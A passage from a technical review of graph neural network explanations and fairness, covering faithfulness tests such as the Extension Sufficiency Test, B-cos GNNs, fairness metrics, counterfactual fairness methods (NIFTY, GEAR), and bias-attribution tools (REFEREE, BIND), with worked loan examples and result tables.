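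The theorem proves that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained three designs in the usual way, with settings that favoured small explanations. The table shows the models that learned their tasks well. The last column gives the share of explanations that the team's new test, described below, rejected as unfaithful.

| Data | Model | Accuracy (%) | What the explanations contained | Rejected (%) |
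|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | About one red or one blue node | 59.3 |
| | DIR | 98.0 | Violet node for label 0, one blue node for label 1 | 70.2 |
| | SMGNN | 98.9 | Green and violet nodes for label 0, nothing for label 1 | 86.8 |
| Digit images | GSAT | 94.7 | The digit and some background | 2.4 |
| | SMGNN | 86.8 | Background pixels | 99.5 |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | Single atoms such as carbon | 64.5 |
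| | SMGNN | 77.9 | Single atoms such as carbon | 75.2 |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | The whole sentence | 0.0 |
| | DIR | 82.5 | Punctuation and words like "the" | 49.5 |
| | SMGNN | 83.0 | Emotional words | 4.3 |

The descriptions of the explanations come from individual training runs, while the percentages are averages over several runs. On the digit images, SMGNN classified 86.8% of the test graphs correctly, but its explanations selected the background. GSAT mostly selected the digit itself. However, GSAT did badly on the coloured nodes and the molecules, and SMGNN did well on sentences. Users therefore can't tell from the design alone whether the explanations are faithful, so someone has to check each trained model.

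The theorem does not cover DIR because DIR always selects a fixed share of the graph. Azzolin and colleagues reduced that share to between 1% and 10%, far below the original settings, so DIR's failures show what can happen when a model is strongly pushed towards small explanations. The coloured dataset was also designed to make failure easy. The digit images and the molecules are better evidence that the problem arises in practice.

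A provider could also produce misleading explanations on purpose without making the model noticeably less accurate.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

A sufficiency test like Fid− checks a single case, in which the explanation is all that remains of the graph. Azzolin and colleagues' Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) also checks what happens when parts of the original graph come back. For an explanation $R$ of a prediction on $G$, it is

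$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. The simplest version asks whether the predicted label changes. An explanation fails if any graph between $R$ and $G$ gives a different label.

The loan example shows what this adds. The label on the full graph is "refuse".

| Explanation | Graphs to test | Scores | Result |
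|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | $b$; $a, b$; $b, c$; $a, b, c$ | 0; 1/2; 0; 1/3 | Fails, because $a$ and $b$ together give a loan |
| $c$ | $c$; $a, c$; $b, c$; $a, b, c$ | 0; 1/2; 0; 1/3 | Fails in the same way |
| $b, c$ | $b, c$; $a, b, c$ | 0; 1/3 | Passes |
| $a, b, c$ | $a, b, c$ | 1/3 | Passes |

The edge to $b$ alone preserves the refusal, so it passes the ordinary sufficiency test. But adding $a$ back raises the score to 1/2 and $v$ gets the loan, so the refusal depended on something the explanation left out. The edges to $b$ and $c$ together guarantee the refusal no matter what else from $v$'s graph is present.

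Logicians call a set a prime implicant if it passes but would fail with any element removed. In this graph, the only prime implicant is $b$ and $c$ together. Other graphs can have several. For example, if $v$ had a third contact with a bad record, any two of the three would guarantee the refusal.

Testing every intermediate graph is possible for small cases. With ten contacts, two of them named in the explanation, there are only 256 graphs to run. For larger graphs, the software draws 50 at random. It always keeps the explanation, keeps each other node with probability 1/2, and then keeps each remaining edge with probability 1/2. It reports the largest change instead of the average, because a large change could be missed when averaged with many small ones.

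Azzolin and colleagues compared EST with older tests on models whose explanations they knew to be unrelated to the predictions. A good test should reject close to 100% of these explanations. They also ran the tests on models whose explanations contained everything relevant, so any rejection was a false alarm. The table gives the range of rejection rates, in percent, across three designs (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN).

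| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 | 1–22 |
| Robust Fid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 | 0–15 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 | Not tested |
| Swapping in the rest of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 | 35–93 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 | 1–7 |

EST was the most reliable overall, although it still missed about half of the bad explanations on two of the datasets. On the coloured nodes, this is mainly because the sampling is random. If a graph has ten red nodes and five blue ones, a random half of them will usually still have more red. Testing more graphs raised the rejection rate to about 65% for GSAT, and testing all of them would catch nearly every case. Most of the other tests cannot improve much this way because they make only one kind of change. Robust Fid−, for instance,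 deletes edges but keeps every node, so the numbers of red and blue nodes never change.

Tests of necessity such as Fid+ are also unsuitable. The classifier depends on the green node, which carries the extractor's message, so removing that node can change the prediction and make the explanation look necessary.

EST does not solve the problem of unfamiliar graphs, and looking for the worst case may make it worse. One strange graph among the 50 is enough to reject a faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a deceptive explanation that passes. False alarms were rare in the table, but that check covered only the coloured nodes and the digits. A molecule with half of its atoms missing is often chemically impossible, so some of the rejections for molecules in ordinary training may be false alarms. A failed test is a reason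 to look more closely, but it does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

The test also does not detect redundancy. If an explanation passes, any larger one that contains it passes too, and the whole graph always passes. GSAT had no rejections on sentences because it returned every word. Anyone who reports the result should therefore also report the size of the explanation, and ideally check whether it still passes when parts are removed.

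### Explanations that change when the model runs again

Another way to check a self-explaining GNN is to run it on its own explanation. If the explanation contains everything that matters, the model should produce the same explanation again, but often it does not. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace this to message passing in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. The extractor scores an edge using the states of the nodes at its ends, and those states depend on the surrounding edges. Lowering the weights of some edges therefore changes the scores of nearby edges, even though the model is the same.

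On graphs with planted house and ring motifs, the scores of motif edges stayed almost constant, while the scores of some other edges varied a lot. Tai and colleagues suggest that the model learns a stable signal that marks some edges as important or unimportant regardless of their surroundings, and that the remaining edges lack this signal, so their scores depend on context. Very strong pressure for small explanations made even the motif edges' scores unstable. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from about 96% to 81%.

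They use this instability to clean up explanations. If an edge has the score $m_1$ in the first run and $m_2$ in the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.9 and then 0.4, while a motif edge scores 0.8 both times. The irrelevant edge ranks first at the start. With $\eta = 1$, its score drops to 0.45 and the motif edge keeps its 0.8. Any value of $\eta$ above about 0.22 is enough to put the two in the right order.

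Tai and colleagues tested this method, Self-Denoising, with four self-explaining designs on four datasets. Agreement with the known answers improved in all 16 combinations, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and the explanations became smaller. Self-Denoising added 4% to 6% to the computing time, while an older method, which trains five models and looks for edges on which their results differ, adds about 400%.

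Faithfulness, as measured by Fid−, improved in many cases but got worse in others. For an attention model on the mutagenicity data, Fid− worsened from 0.37% to 1.22%. Tai and colleagues think unfamiliar graphs and redundant edges may be responsible. A more basic concern is that the classifier made its prediction from the original scores, so an unstable edge with a high score may have influenced the result. Lowering that score afterwards makes the explanation look cleaner but may hide an edge the model used. Training the classifier further on the corrected scores, which Tai and colleagues also try, removes the mismatch for future predictions but does not explain the earlier ones.

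A consistent explanation is not necessarily faithful either. In the example with coloured nodes, running the extractor on the green node alone gives zero red and zero blue nodes. Since the counts are equal, it returns the green node again. The explanation is consistent but unrelated to how the model counts. The violet node does fail the check, because both counts are again zero and the extractor returns green instead of violet.

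### B-cos GNNs and exact contributions

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, take a different approach and change the model's arithmetic so that an explanation follows directly from the computation. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by learned weights and then applies a nonlinear function. A B-cos unit instead scales its output by how well the input $x$ lines up with a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1:

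$$\|x\| \, |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B} \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\cos(x, \hat w)\big) = \big(|\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1} \hat w\big) \cdot x.$$

The right-hand side shows that, for any given input, the unit is a weighted sum of the features, with weights that depend on that input. If every layer has this form and the nodes combine their messages by adding them, the same is true of the whole GNN. Multiplying each feature by its overall weight then gives contributions that add up exactly to the model's output, without a separate explainer or masks.

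Groß and colleagues built a GIN in this way, with $B = 2$, and tested it on three datasets with known answers. The table gives the overlap between the top-ranked nodes and the known answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Houses and rings | Benzene rings with two halogens | Digit images | Time per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos GIN | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.6–1.2 ms |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.4–0.7 ms |
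| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 61–78 ms |
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 291–327 ms |

These scores measure plausibility, as Groß and colleagues point out. They also compare explanations of different models, since the last two methods explained an ordinary GIN. Part of the lead may therefore come from the B-cos GIN relying more on the known pattern, rather than from more faithful explanations.

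The change lowers accuracy on some real data. Compared with an ordinary GIN, the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on molecules tested against lung cancer cells and from 0.79 to 0.73 on molecules that may inhibit HIV. The score was the same on a node classification task and higher on the digit images.

Groß and colleagues consider the explanations faithful by construction. The explanations are faithful in that the contributions add up to the output, but the contributions do not show what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a single unit with $B = 2$, the weight vector $(1, 0)$ and the input $(3, 4)$ has a cosine of 0.6 and an output of $5 \times 0.36 = 1.8$. The first feature contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. But if the second feature were 0 instead of 4, the input would align exactly with the weight vector and the output would rise to 3. The second feature therefore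 lowered the output by 1.2 through its effect on the input-dependent weights, even though its contribution is 0.

In the loan example, $b$ and $c$ would disappear from the explanation of the refusal because their records are 0, as they do with integrated gradients and a baseline of 0. The lender could add a second feature that is 1 for people who did not repay, as Groß and colleagues added an inverted brightness value to the digit images so that dark areas could contribute. The lender would also have to replace the mean with a sum, because Groß and colleagues have not extended the method to averages or attention. Even then, the explanation would assign contributions to people and their features but not to the edges between them. The lender would still have to delete the edge between $v$ and $b$ and run the model again to find out whether $v$ would have got the loan without it.

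## What counts as unfair treatment in a graph

A faithful explanation can show that $b$ and $c$ led to the refusal of $v$, but not whether refusing someone for that reason is fair. Some fairness measures compare how often a model favours members of different groups. Others test whether one person's prediction would have been different if that person had belonged to another group. A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. On a graph, it can also disadvantage a group without using a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age.

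### Statistical parity and equal opportunity

Let $\hat y = 1$ be a favourable prediction, $y = 1$ a favourable true label (here, that the person would repay) and $s$ the person's group. The two most common measures, as Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, define them for GNNs, are

$$\Delta_{SP} = |r_0 - r_1|, \qquad \Delta_{EO} = |t_0 - t_1|.$$

The statistical parity gap $\Delta_{SP}$ compares the two groups' approval rates among all applicants, $r_s = P(\hat y = 1 \mid s)$, where $s$ is the group (0 or 1). The equal opportunity gap $\Delta_{EO}$ compares their approval rates among only the applicants who would repay, $t_s = P(\hat y = 1 \mid y = 1, s)$.

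Suppose a lender has four applicants from each of two groups and approves three in the first group and one in the second. The statistical parity gap is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. If the four approved applicants are the only ones who would repay, the equal opportunity gap is 0 and the lender has made no mistakes. The table compares this with two ways of equalising the approval rates.

| Loans in each group | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Correct decisions |
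|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 6 of 8 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 8 |

If each group gets two loans, one reliable applicant in the first group is refused. If each gets three, both gaps close, but two loans go to people who will default. No rule with equal approval rates can get more than six decisions right, because the groups repay at different rates.

Equal opportunity takes the true labels as given. If one group repays less often because of past discrimination, the measure does not penalize the model for reflecting that difference. A lender also rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

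How much fairness conflicts with accuracy depends on the data. In *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, Sasaki (2025) tested up to 96 combinations of debiasing method, GNN type and stopping rule on each of nine graphs. On a graph of people from Wikidata, the correlation between AUC and the statistical parity gap was 0.87, so more accurate models tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.62 on a credit dataset and −0.23 on a large social network.

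The Wikidata task is to predict who is a politician, with gender as the sensitive attribute. In the labelled data, 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of 56 percentage points between the shares of men and women it predicts to be politicians. FairSIN, a method designed to reduce bias, raised a GCN's accuracy from 67% to 73% and its gap from 2 to 21 points.

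Closing a gap can also make predictions worse for the better-served group. In *Trade less Accuracy for Fairness and Trade-off Explanation for GNN*, Liu, Zhang and Xie compare nodes with many links and nodes with few. GNNs tend to classify well-connected nodes more accurately because the extra links provide more information. Deleting those links would remove this advantage, but only by making predictions for the well-connected nodes less accurate.

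The same paper warns against comparing average probabilities. If four people in one group each score 0.5 and four in the other score 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, both groups average 0.5. But if a loan requires a score of at least 0.5, the first group gets four loans and the second gets two.

### How links carry group membership

A graph's links can still reveal a sensitive attribute after it is deleted from the input, because people tend to form links with others like themselves. Dai and Wang studied Pokec, a Slovak social network, with users' region as the sensitive attribute. In one of their two samples, 842,961 of 882,765 links, or 95%, connected people from the same region.

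Message passing can turn such links into a reliable sign of group membership, because averaging over contacts evens out the differences between individuals but preserves the difference between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other have a harmless-looking feature, such as an account at a certain bank. Guessing a person's group from whether that person has the feature is right 60% of the time. If the person has 25 contacts, all from the same group as the person, guessing from whether most of the contacts have it is right 85% of the time.

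Contacts from the other group weaken this effect. If a share $q$ of the contacts belongs to the person's own group, the difference between the two groups' averages shrinks by a factor of $|2q - 1|$, while the variance within each group falls to about 1/25. The averages therefore separate the groups better than the original feature does if

$$25\,(2q-1)^2 > 1,$$

which holds when $q$ is above 60% or below 40%. *FMP* (2022) derives a sufficient condition of this form for GCN-like message passing to increase bias.

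Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on Pokec in *BeMap*. They trained a GCN and an ordinary neural network to predict a label, leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs. They then trained a classifier to predict each person's group from the vectors that each model's first layer produced. The classifier could do no better than assign everyone to the majority group when it used the ordinary network's vectors, but with the GCN's vectors it did much better for people whose neighbours mostly belonged to the minority. The paper's remedy is to sample each person's neighbours so that both groups are equally represented.

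Dai and Wang's table compares the predictions of an ordinary neural network, which ignores the links, with those of a GCN. The third dataset consists of basketball players, grouped by whether they are from the United States. The label is whether a player's salary is above the median. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy without links | Accuracy with GCN | $\Delta_{SP}$ without links | $\Delta_{SP}$ with GCN | $\Delta_{EO}$ without links | $\Delta_{EO}$ with GCN |
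|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 65.3 | 70.2 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-n | 63.1 | 70.5 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 12.8 |
| NBA players | 63.6 | 71.2 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 17.8 |

Both gaps grew on all three datasets, although the increase in $\Delta_{SP}$ on the basketball player dataset is within the variation between runs. The higher accuracy does not by itself explain the larger equal opportunity gaps, since a perfect classifier would have none.

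The gap varies widely between studies. Dai and Wang reported a statistical parity gap of 9.6 points for GCNs on 66,569 Pokec-n users. For GCNs on the same users, Sasaki found a gap of 2.6 points, and *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported 3.75. The studies prepared the data and trained the models differently, so an auditor has to measure the gap on the model in use.

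### Counterfactual fairness

A gap between groups does not show whether group membership affected a particular person's prediction. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses this directly. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, state the condition for a person with features $x$ and group $s$ as

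$$P(\hat Y_{S \leftarrow s} = y \mid X = x, S = s) = P(\hat Y_{S \leftarrow s'} = y \mid X = x, S = s)$$

for every prediction $y$ and every other group $s'$. The term $\hat Y_{S \leftarrow s'}$ is the prediction the person would have received as a member of $s'$. Computing it requires a structural causal model to work out what else about the person would have been different.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that tax officials use to detect fraud. They assume that a person's income, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals 0.5, plus 0.2 for locals, plus a personal component. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his personal component is 0.2. If he were an immigrant, his personal component would be the same, but his income would be 0.7. The fraud model is counterfactually fair to Bob if it gives both versions of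 him the same score.

A counterfactual fairness check changes a person's sensitive attribute, along with everything that attribute affects, and tests whether the prediction stays the same. A counterfactual explanation, despite the similar name, is found by changing the input until the prediction changes, for example by deleting the edge to $b$.

The lender's model doesn't use $v$'s group as an input. If we change only that entry in the data, the score stays at 1/3 and the model appears fair. But suppose that, as a member of the other group, $v$ would have grown up in a different district and had three contacts with records of 1, 1 and 0. The score would then be 2/3 and $v$ would get the loan. Whether the model counts as fair therefore depends on whether we change only $v$'s group or also the contacts that would change with it.

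### NIFTY and flipping the attribute

Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, use the narrower reading of unfair treatment. Their method, NIFTY, trains a GNN to produce the same vector for a node when its sensitive attribute is flipped and nothing else changes. During training, NIFTY makes altered copies of the graph with flipped sensitive attributes, slightly changed features and some missing edges. The loss combines the usual classification error with a penalty for differences between the vectors from the original and altered graphs. NIFTY also rescales the model's weights to limit how much a change in a node's own features can affect its vector.

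Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of people whose predicted label changed when they flipped the attribute. On a graph of 1,000 German bank clients with gender as the attribute, NIFTY reduced this share for a GCN from 21.4% to 1.1%. The statistical parity gap fell from 41.9 to 15.1 points, but the AUC also fell, from 74.0 to 70.3.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For a GraphSAGE model of defendants released on bail, with race as the attribute, NIFTY reduced the share of changed labels from 6.4% to 0.5%, but the statistical parity gap rose from 1.8 to 6.4 points. A model can stop responding to the race entry and still rely on features or links associated with race. Any model that does not take the attribute as input, including the one that refused $v$, scores perfectly on the flipping test.

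### GEAR and changing the neighbourhood

Ma and colleagues object that flipping ignores two kinds of influence. A person's group can affect that person's other features and links, and the groups of a person's contacts can affect the prediction too. If $b$ had belonged to another group and had therefore been able to repay, $v$'s score would have been 2/3, even though nothing about $v$ had changed. Their method, GEAR, tries to make predictions insensitive to all of these influences:

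1. For each person, the software selects a small neighbourhood of the most influential nodes.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, learns to rebuild the neighbourhood's features and links from a compressed version plus everyone's group. An opposing network tries to guess the neighbourhood's group composition from the compressed version, and training makes this as hard as possible.
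3. The software changes the person's own group, or randomly changes those of the neighbours, and has the autoencoder rebuild the neighbourhood.
4. The GNN learns to predict the label while giving the person similar vectors in the original and rebuilt neighbourhoods.

To test the result, Ma and colleagues assigned none, half or all of the people to one group, generated the features and links that would follow, and measured the share of predictions that changed. The table gives these shares and the statistical parity gaps, both in percent. The sensitive attribute is race in the bail data and age in the credit data.

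| Dataset | Changed: GCN | Changed: NIFTY | Changed: GEAR | Gap: GCN | Gap: NIFTY | Gap: GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10.1 | 20.8 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 19.9 | 6.4 |
| Bail | 13.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Credit | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 10.4 |

GEAR almost eliminated the changes but hardly affected the gap on the credit data. Ma and colleagues assume that nothing else in the causal model influences a person's group. If that is true and the predictions do not depend on group, both groups should receive favourable predictions at about the same rate. A gap of 10 points is too large to be chance in a test set of about 6,000 people, so the causal model probably misses some of the ways age is connected with the other data.

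The true causal model is known only for the synthetic data. For the other two datasets, Ma and colleagues fitted a simple causal model. They tried several and report generally consistent results, but give figures for only one.

The bail and credit results also warrant caution because, as Sasaki points out, these datasets are really tables in which researchers linked people with similar records. People linked in the credit data may not know each other, so the experiments provide little evidence about how real social ties would change with a person's group.

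### Later approaches

Wo and colleagues consider both kinds of counterfactual unrealistic, since flipping ignores the consequences of group membership and GEAR's rebuilt neighbourhoods do not exist. They instead search the data for a similar real person from the other group. Their method, Fair-ICD, replaces links within a group with links to such people. On Pokec-n, this raised the average number of neighbours from the other group from 0.73 to 8.13, and the GCN's statistical parity gap fell from 3.75 to 0.67 points with no loss of accuracy. However, a smaller gap on a rewired graph does not show what would have happened to any one person had they belonged to another group.

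Simple flipping is still used, for example in *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025). *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) instead estimates which links would exist if people did not favour their own group. It bases the estimate on similar people, judging similarity only by non-sensitive features, and concludes that the new links are independent of the sensitive attribute. That does not follow if the non-sensitive features are associated with group, as the bank account was in the example above.

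Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, measure the effect of changing everyone's group at once. They generated links and causal effects for a credit dataset, so the true effect was known. One GCN was trained to be fair by a causal measure that treats people as independent. Its effect was 0.007 on that measure, but the true effect across the network was 0.70, so moving everyone from one group to the other would change the rate of favourable predictions by 70 percentage points. A GCN trained for statistical parity had a true effect of 0.19, and the paper's own method, MPVA, reduced the true effect to 0.007. The data were generated from the type of causal model that MPVA assumes, so MPVA may do less well on real networks.

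Dai and colleagues also show when such an effect cannot be calculated. Their method requires that unmeasured influences on people's features be unrelated to those people's positions in the network. For example, a town's prosperity may affect both its residents' incomes and how many people they know. If the data do not record prosperity, researchers generally cannot calculate the effect from observational data, however many people the data include.

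### When the causal graph is uncertain

The main objection to counterfactual fairness is that its verdict depends on an assumed causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which that is separate from the graph of people the GNN uses. If $v$ met all three contacts through a job that was equally open to both groups, $v$ would have had the same contacts in either group, and the refusal would be counterfactually fair. The lender's records contain the contacts but not why $v$ has them.

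More data may not show which causal graph is correct, because different graphs can produce the same statistical pattern. For example, $A \to B \to C$ and $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ both imply that $A$ and $C$ are independent once $B$ is known. With ten variables, there are about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ possible causal graphs.

Valério and colleagues respond by testing many plausible causal graphs instead of choosing one. The user first states what is known, such as that income cannot influence race. The software draws 100 random resamples of the data and finds the causal graphs that fit each one. It then calculates the counterfactuals under every graph and reports the average result with a 95% interval.

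This was tested on synthetic data with a group variable and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The table shows the share of people with an unfavourable prediction who would have received a favourable one if they had been in the other group.

| What the user specifies | Average share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| The features cannot influence group | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
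| Group does not influence $X_1$ | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |

With no prior knowledge, the result is compatible with anything from no unfairness to a great deal. Depending on which assumption is added, the evidence of unfairness can become strong or almost disappear. The interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after the auditor's assumptions, so wrongly ruling out an influence can produce a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

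Valério and colleagues also tested three models that predict whether defendants in Florida will reoffend. None of the models used race as an input, so flipping race alone would not have changed their predictions. But under the causal graphs that fitted the data, 27% to 42% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been Black. The intervals were at most about five percentage points wide.

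These tests used tabular data, not GNNs. The method assumes that the data include every relevant variable and that the people in them are independent of one another, but borrowers in a network are not independent. For $v$, an auditor could still state several possible causal graphs and report the decision under each. The decision would be a refusal if the contacts would have been the same, and a loan if their records would have been 1, 1 and 0.

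## Tracing unfairness to edges, features and training examples

If a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, the statistical parity gap is 20 points, but that figure doesn't show which links, features or past cases produced the gap. Explainers such as GNNExplainer don't identify them either, because each run explains one prediction and the gap depends on all the predictions. Since 2022 researchers have adapted these tools to explain the gap itself. Most of the resulting methods look for parts of the graph or the training data whose removal would make the gap smaller.

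### Node-level bias

In *On Structural Explanation of Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) first measure how much one person's score affects the gap in predicted probabilities between two groups. Their method, REFEREE, uses probabilities rather than decisions because a change in one person's links often shifts the probability without changing the decision.

REFEREE measures the difference between the groups with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. For two groups of equal size, this means pairing the highest score with the highest, the second with the second and so on, and averaging the differences. Suppose a model gives approval scores of 0.8 and 0.6 in one group and 0.4 and 0.2 in the other. The distance is

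$$D = \frac{|0.8 - 0.4| + |0.6 - 0.2|}{2} = 0.4.$$

The node-level bias of person $i$ is

$$B_i = D - D_{\min}(i),$$

where $D_{\min}(i)$ is the smallest distance one can reach by changing only that person's score. The table shows the best change for each of the four people.

| Person's score | Best new score | Distance after the change | Node-level bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
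| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The person with the best score has as much node-level bias as the person with the worst, so a high value does not mean that the model treated somebody badly. The four values add up to 1.0, but the distance is only 0.4, so they are not shares of that distance. Node-level bias also does not depend on whether a score is accurate, so the applicant with 0.2 would still have a bias of 0.3 even if they were very likely to default.

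The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes REFEREE's measure as the sensitivity of a prediction to changes in the person's neighbourhood. However, the original definition changes the score directly, and the neighbourhood matters only in the next step, when REFEREE looks for the edges that push the score up or down.

### Edges that widen the gap and edges that narrow it

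REFEREE fits two edge masks to each person's computation graph. The bias explainer searches for edges that, when kept alone, give the person a score that maximizes the distance between the groups, and the fairness explainer searches for edges that minimize that distance. Both masks are needed because an edge that adds no bias may be irrelevant to the prediction rather than make it fairer.

The software minimises a loss with four parts:

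$$\mathcal{L} = (W_{\text{fair}} - W_{\text{bias}}) - \alpha\, \mathrm{Diff} + \beta\, L_{\text{fid}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{size}}.$$

$W_{\text{bias}}$ and $W_{\text{fair}}$ are the distances between the groups after the software recomputes the person's score from the corresponding set of edges. $\mathrm{Diff}$ measures how much the two masks differ. Without this term, the two searches tend to find similar edges, because one person's score barely changes the distance in a large population. The fidelity constraint $L_{\text{fid}}$ penalises a set of edges that does not reproduce the model's original label, and $L_{\text{size}}$ penalises large sets.

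The fidelity constraint can conflict with the fairness explainer's objective. Suppose $v$ belongs to the group with lower scores. The edges to $b$ and $c$ alone give $v$ a score of 0, which keeps the refusal and widens the gap, so they make a good bias explanation. The edge to $a$ alone gives a score of 1 and would normally narrow the gap, but it also turns the refusal into a loan. Among the sets of edges that keep the refusal, only the full set of three gives a score above 0. A strict fidelity constraint would therefore make the whole graph the fairness explanation. REFEREE uses a penalty instead, so the result depends on the weight $\beta$.

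Dong and colleagues tested REFEREE on datasets of German bank clients, defendants released on bail, and credit card users. For 50 randomly chosen people in each dataset, they measured how far each set of edges raised or lowered the node-level bias. The table compares REFEREE, using GNNExplainer to fit the masks, to a version of GNNExplainer that has the bias goal but no term for keeping the two sets different. The figures are in ten-thousandths.

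| Dataset | Increase, adapted GNNExplainer | Increase, REFEREE | Decrease, adapted GNNExplainer | Decrease, REFEREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German clients | 5.17 | 14.29 | 3.37 | 14.45 |
| Bail | 1.74 | 13.94 | 3.55 | 12.05 |
| Credit cards | 7.41 | 10.30 | 9.24 | 15.07 |

REFEREE found more influential edges in every case. The figures are normalised, so they can be used to rank the methods but cannot be converted into percentage points of an approval gap. The selected edges reproduced the original label in 84% to 92% of cases, about the same as ordinary GNNExplainer. That check tests only whether the edges are sufficient by themselves, and unfaithful explanations can pass it. In the test of node-level bias, each explanation could also contain up to 500 edges, far more than a loan officer could review.

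To see whether these edges matter for the whole population, the team sampled up to 20% of the German clients and deleted the edges that appeared in each client's bias explanation but not in the fairness explanation. The statistical parity gap, the equal opportunity gap and accuracy all fell as the sample grew. This test compared REFEREE only with other explainers, so it is unclear how much random deletions would have reduced the gaps.

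### Training examples behind the gap

A model may also treat groups differently because of its training examples. In *Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) ask how the gap between groups would change if one person had been missing from the training data. The direct way to find out is to remove that person, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for each of a thousand training nodes takes a thousand training runs.

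Their method, BIND, estimates the answer from the finished model. It again uses the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predicted probabilities, here called $\Gamma$, because losing one training node rarely changes any predicted label. For a training node $v$, the estimated change is

$$\Delta\Gamma(v) \approx \frac{1}{m} \left(\frac{\partial \Gamma}{\partial W}\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1} \left( \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial W} + \frac{\partial \tilde L_v}{\partial W} \right),$$

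where $W$ stands for the model's weights and $m$ is the number of training nodes. The last bracket shows how strongly $v$ pulled on the weights during training. $L_v$ is the loss on $v$ itself, and $\tilde L_v$ is the change that $v$'s presence makes to the losses of nearby training nodes, which receive messages from $v$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, turns this pull into a change in the weights. The first bracket turns the change in the weights into a change in the gap. A negative result means that the gap would shrink without $v$.

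A model with a single weight shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose training sets the weight to the mean of four node labels, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the gap is 0.4 times the weight. The weight is then 0.5 and the gap is 0.2. The formula predicts that removing one of the nodes labelled 1 changes the gap by $\frac{1}{4} \times 0.4 \times (0.5 - 1) = -0.05$. Retraining on the other three nodes gives a weight of 1/3, so the gap actually changes by −0.067. With 1,000 nodes, half of them labelled 1, the estimate is −0.0002 and is off by about 0.1%.

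In trained GCNs, BIND was more than 450 times as fast as retraining. Its estimates for sets of nodes correlated with the true changes at above 0.9 on all four datasets. Dong and colleagues then deleted the nodes BIND identified as most harmful, up to 1% or 10% of the training nodes, and retrained the GCN. The sensitive attribute is race in the income and bail data and region in the two samples from the Pokec social network. The table gives accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

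| Dataset | Nodes deleted | Accuracy | $\Delta_{SP}$ | $\Delta_{EO}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 74.7 | 25.9 | 32.3 |
| | 1% | 75.2 | 19.2 | 26.4 |
| | 10% | 71.7 | 14.7 | 16.2 |
| Bail | None | 89.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| | 1% | 88.7 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
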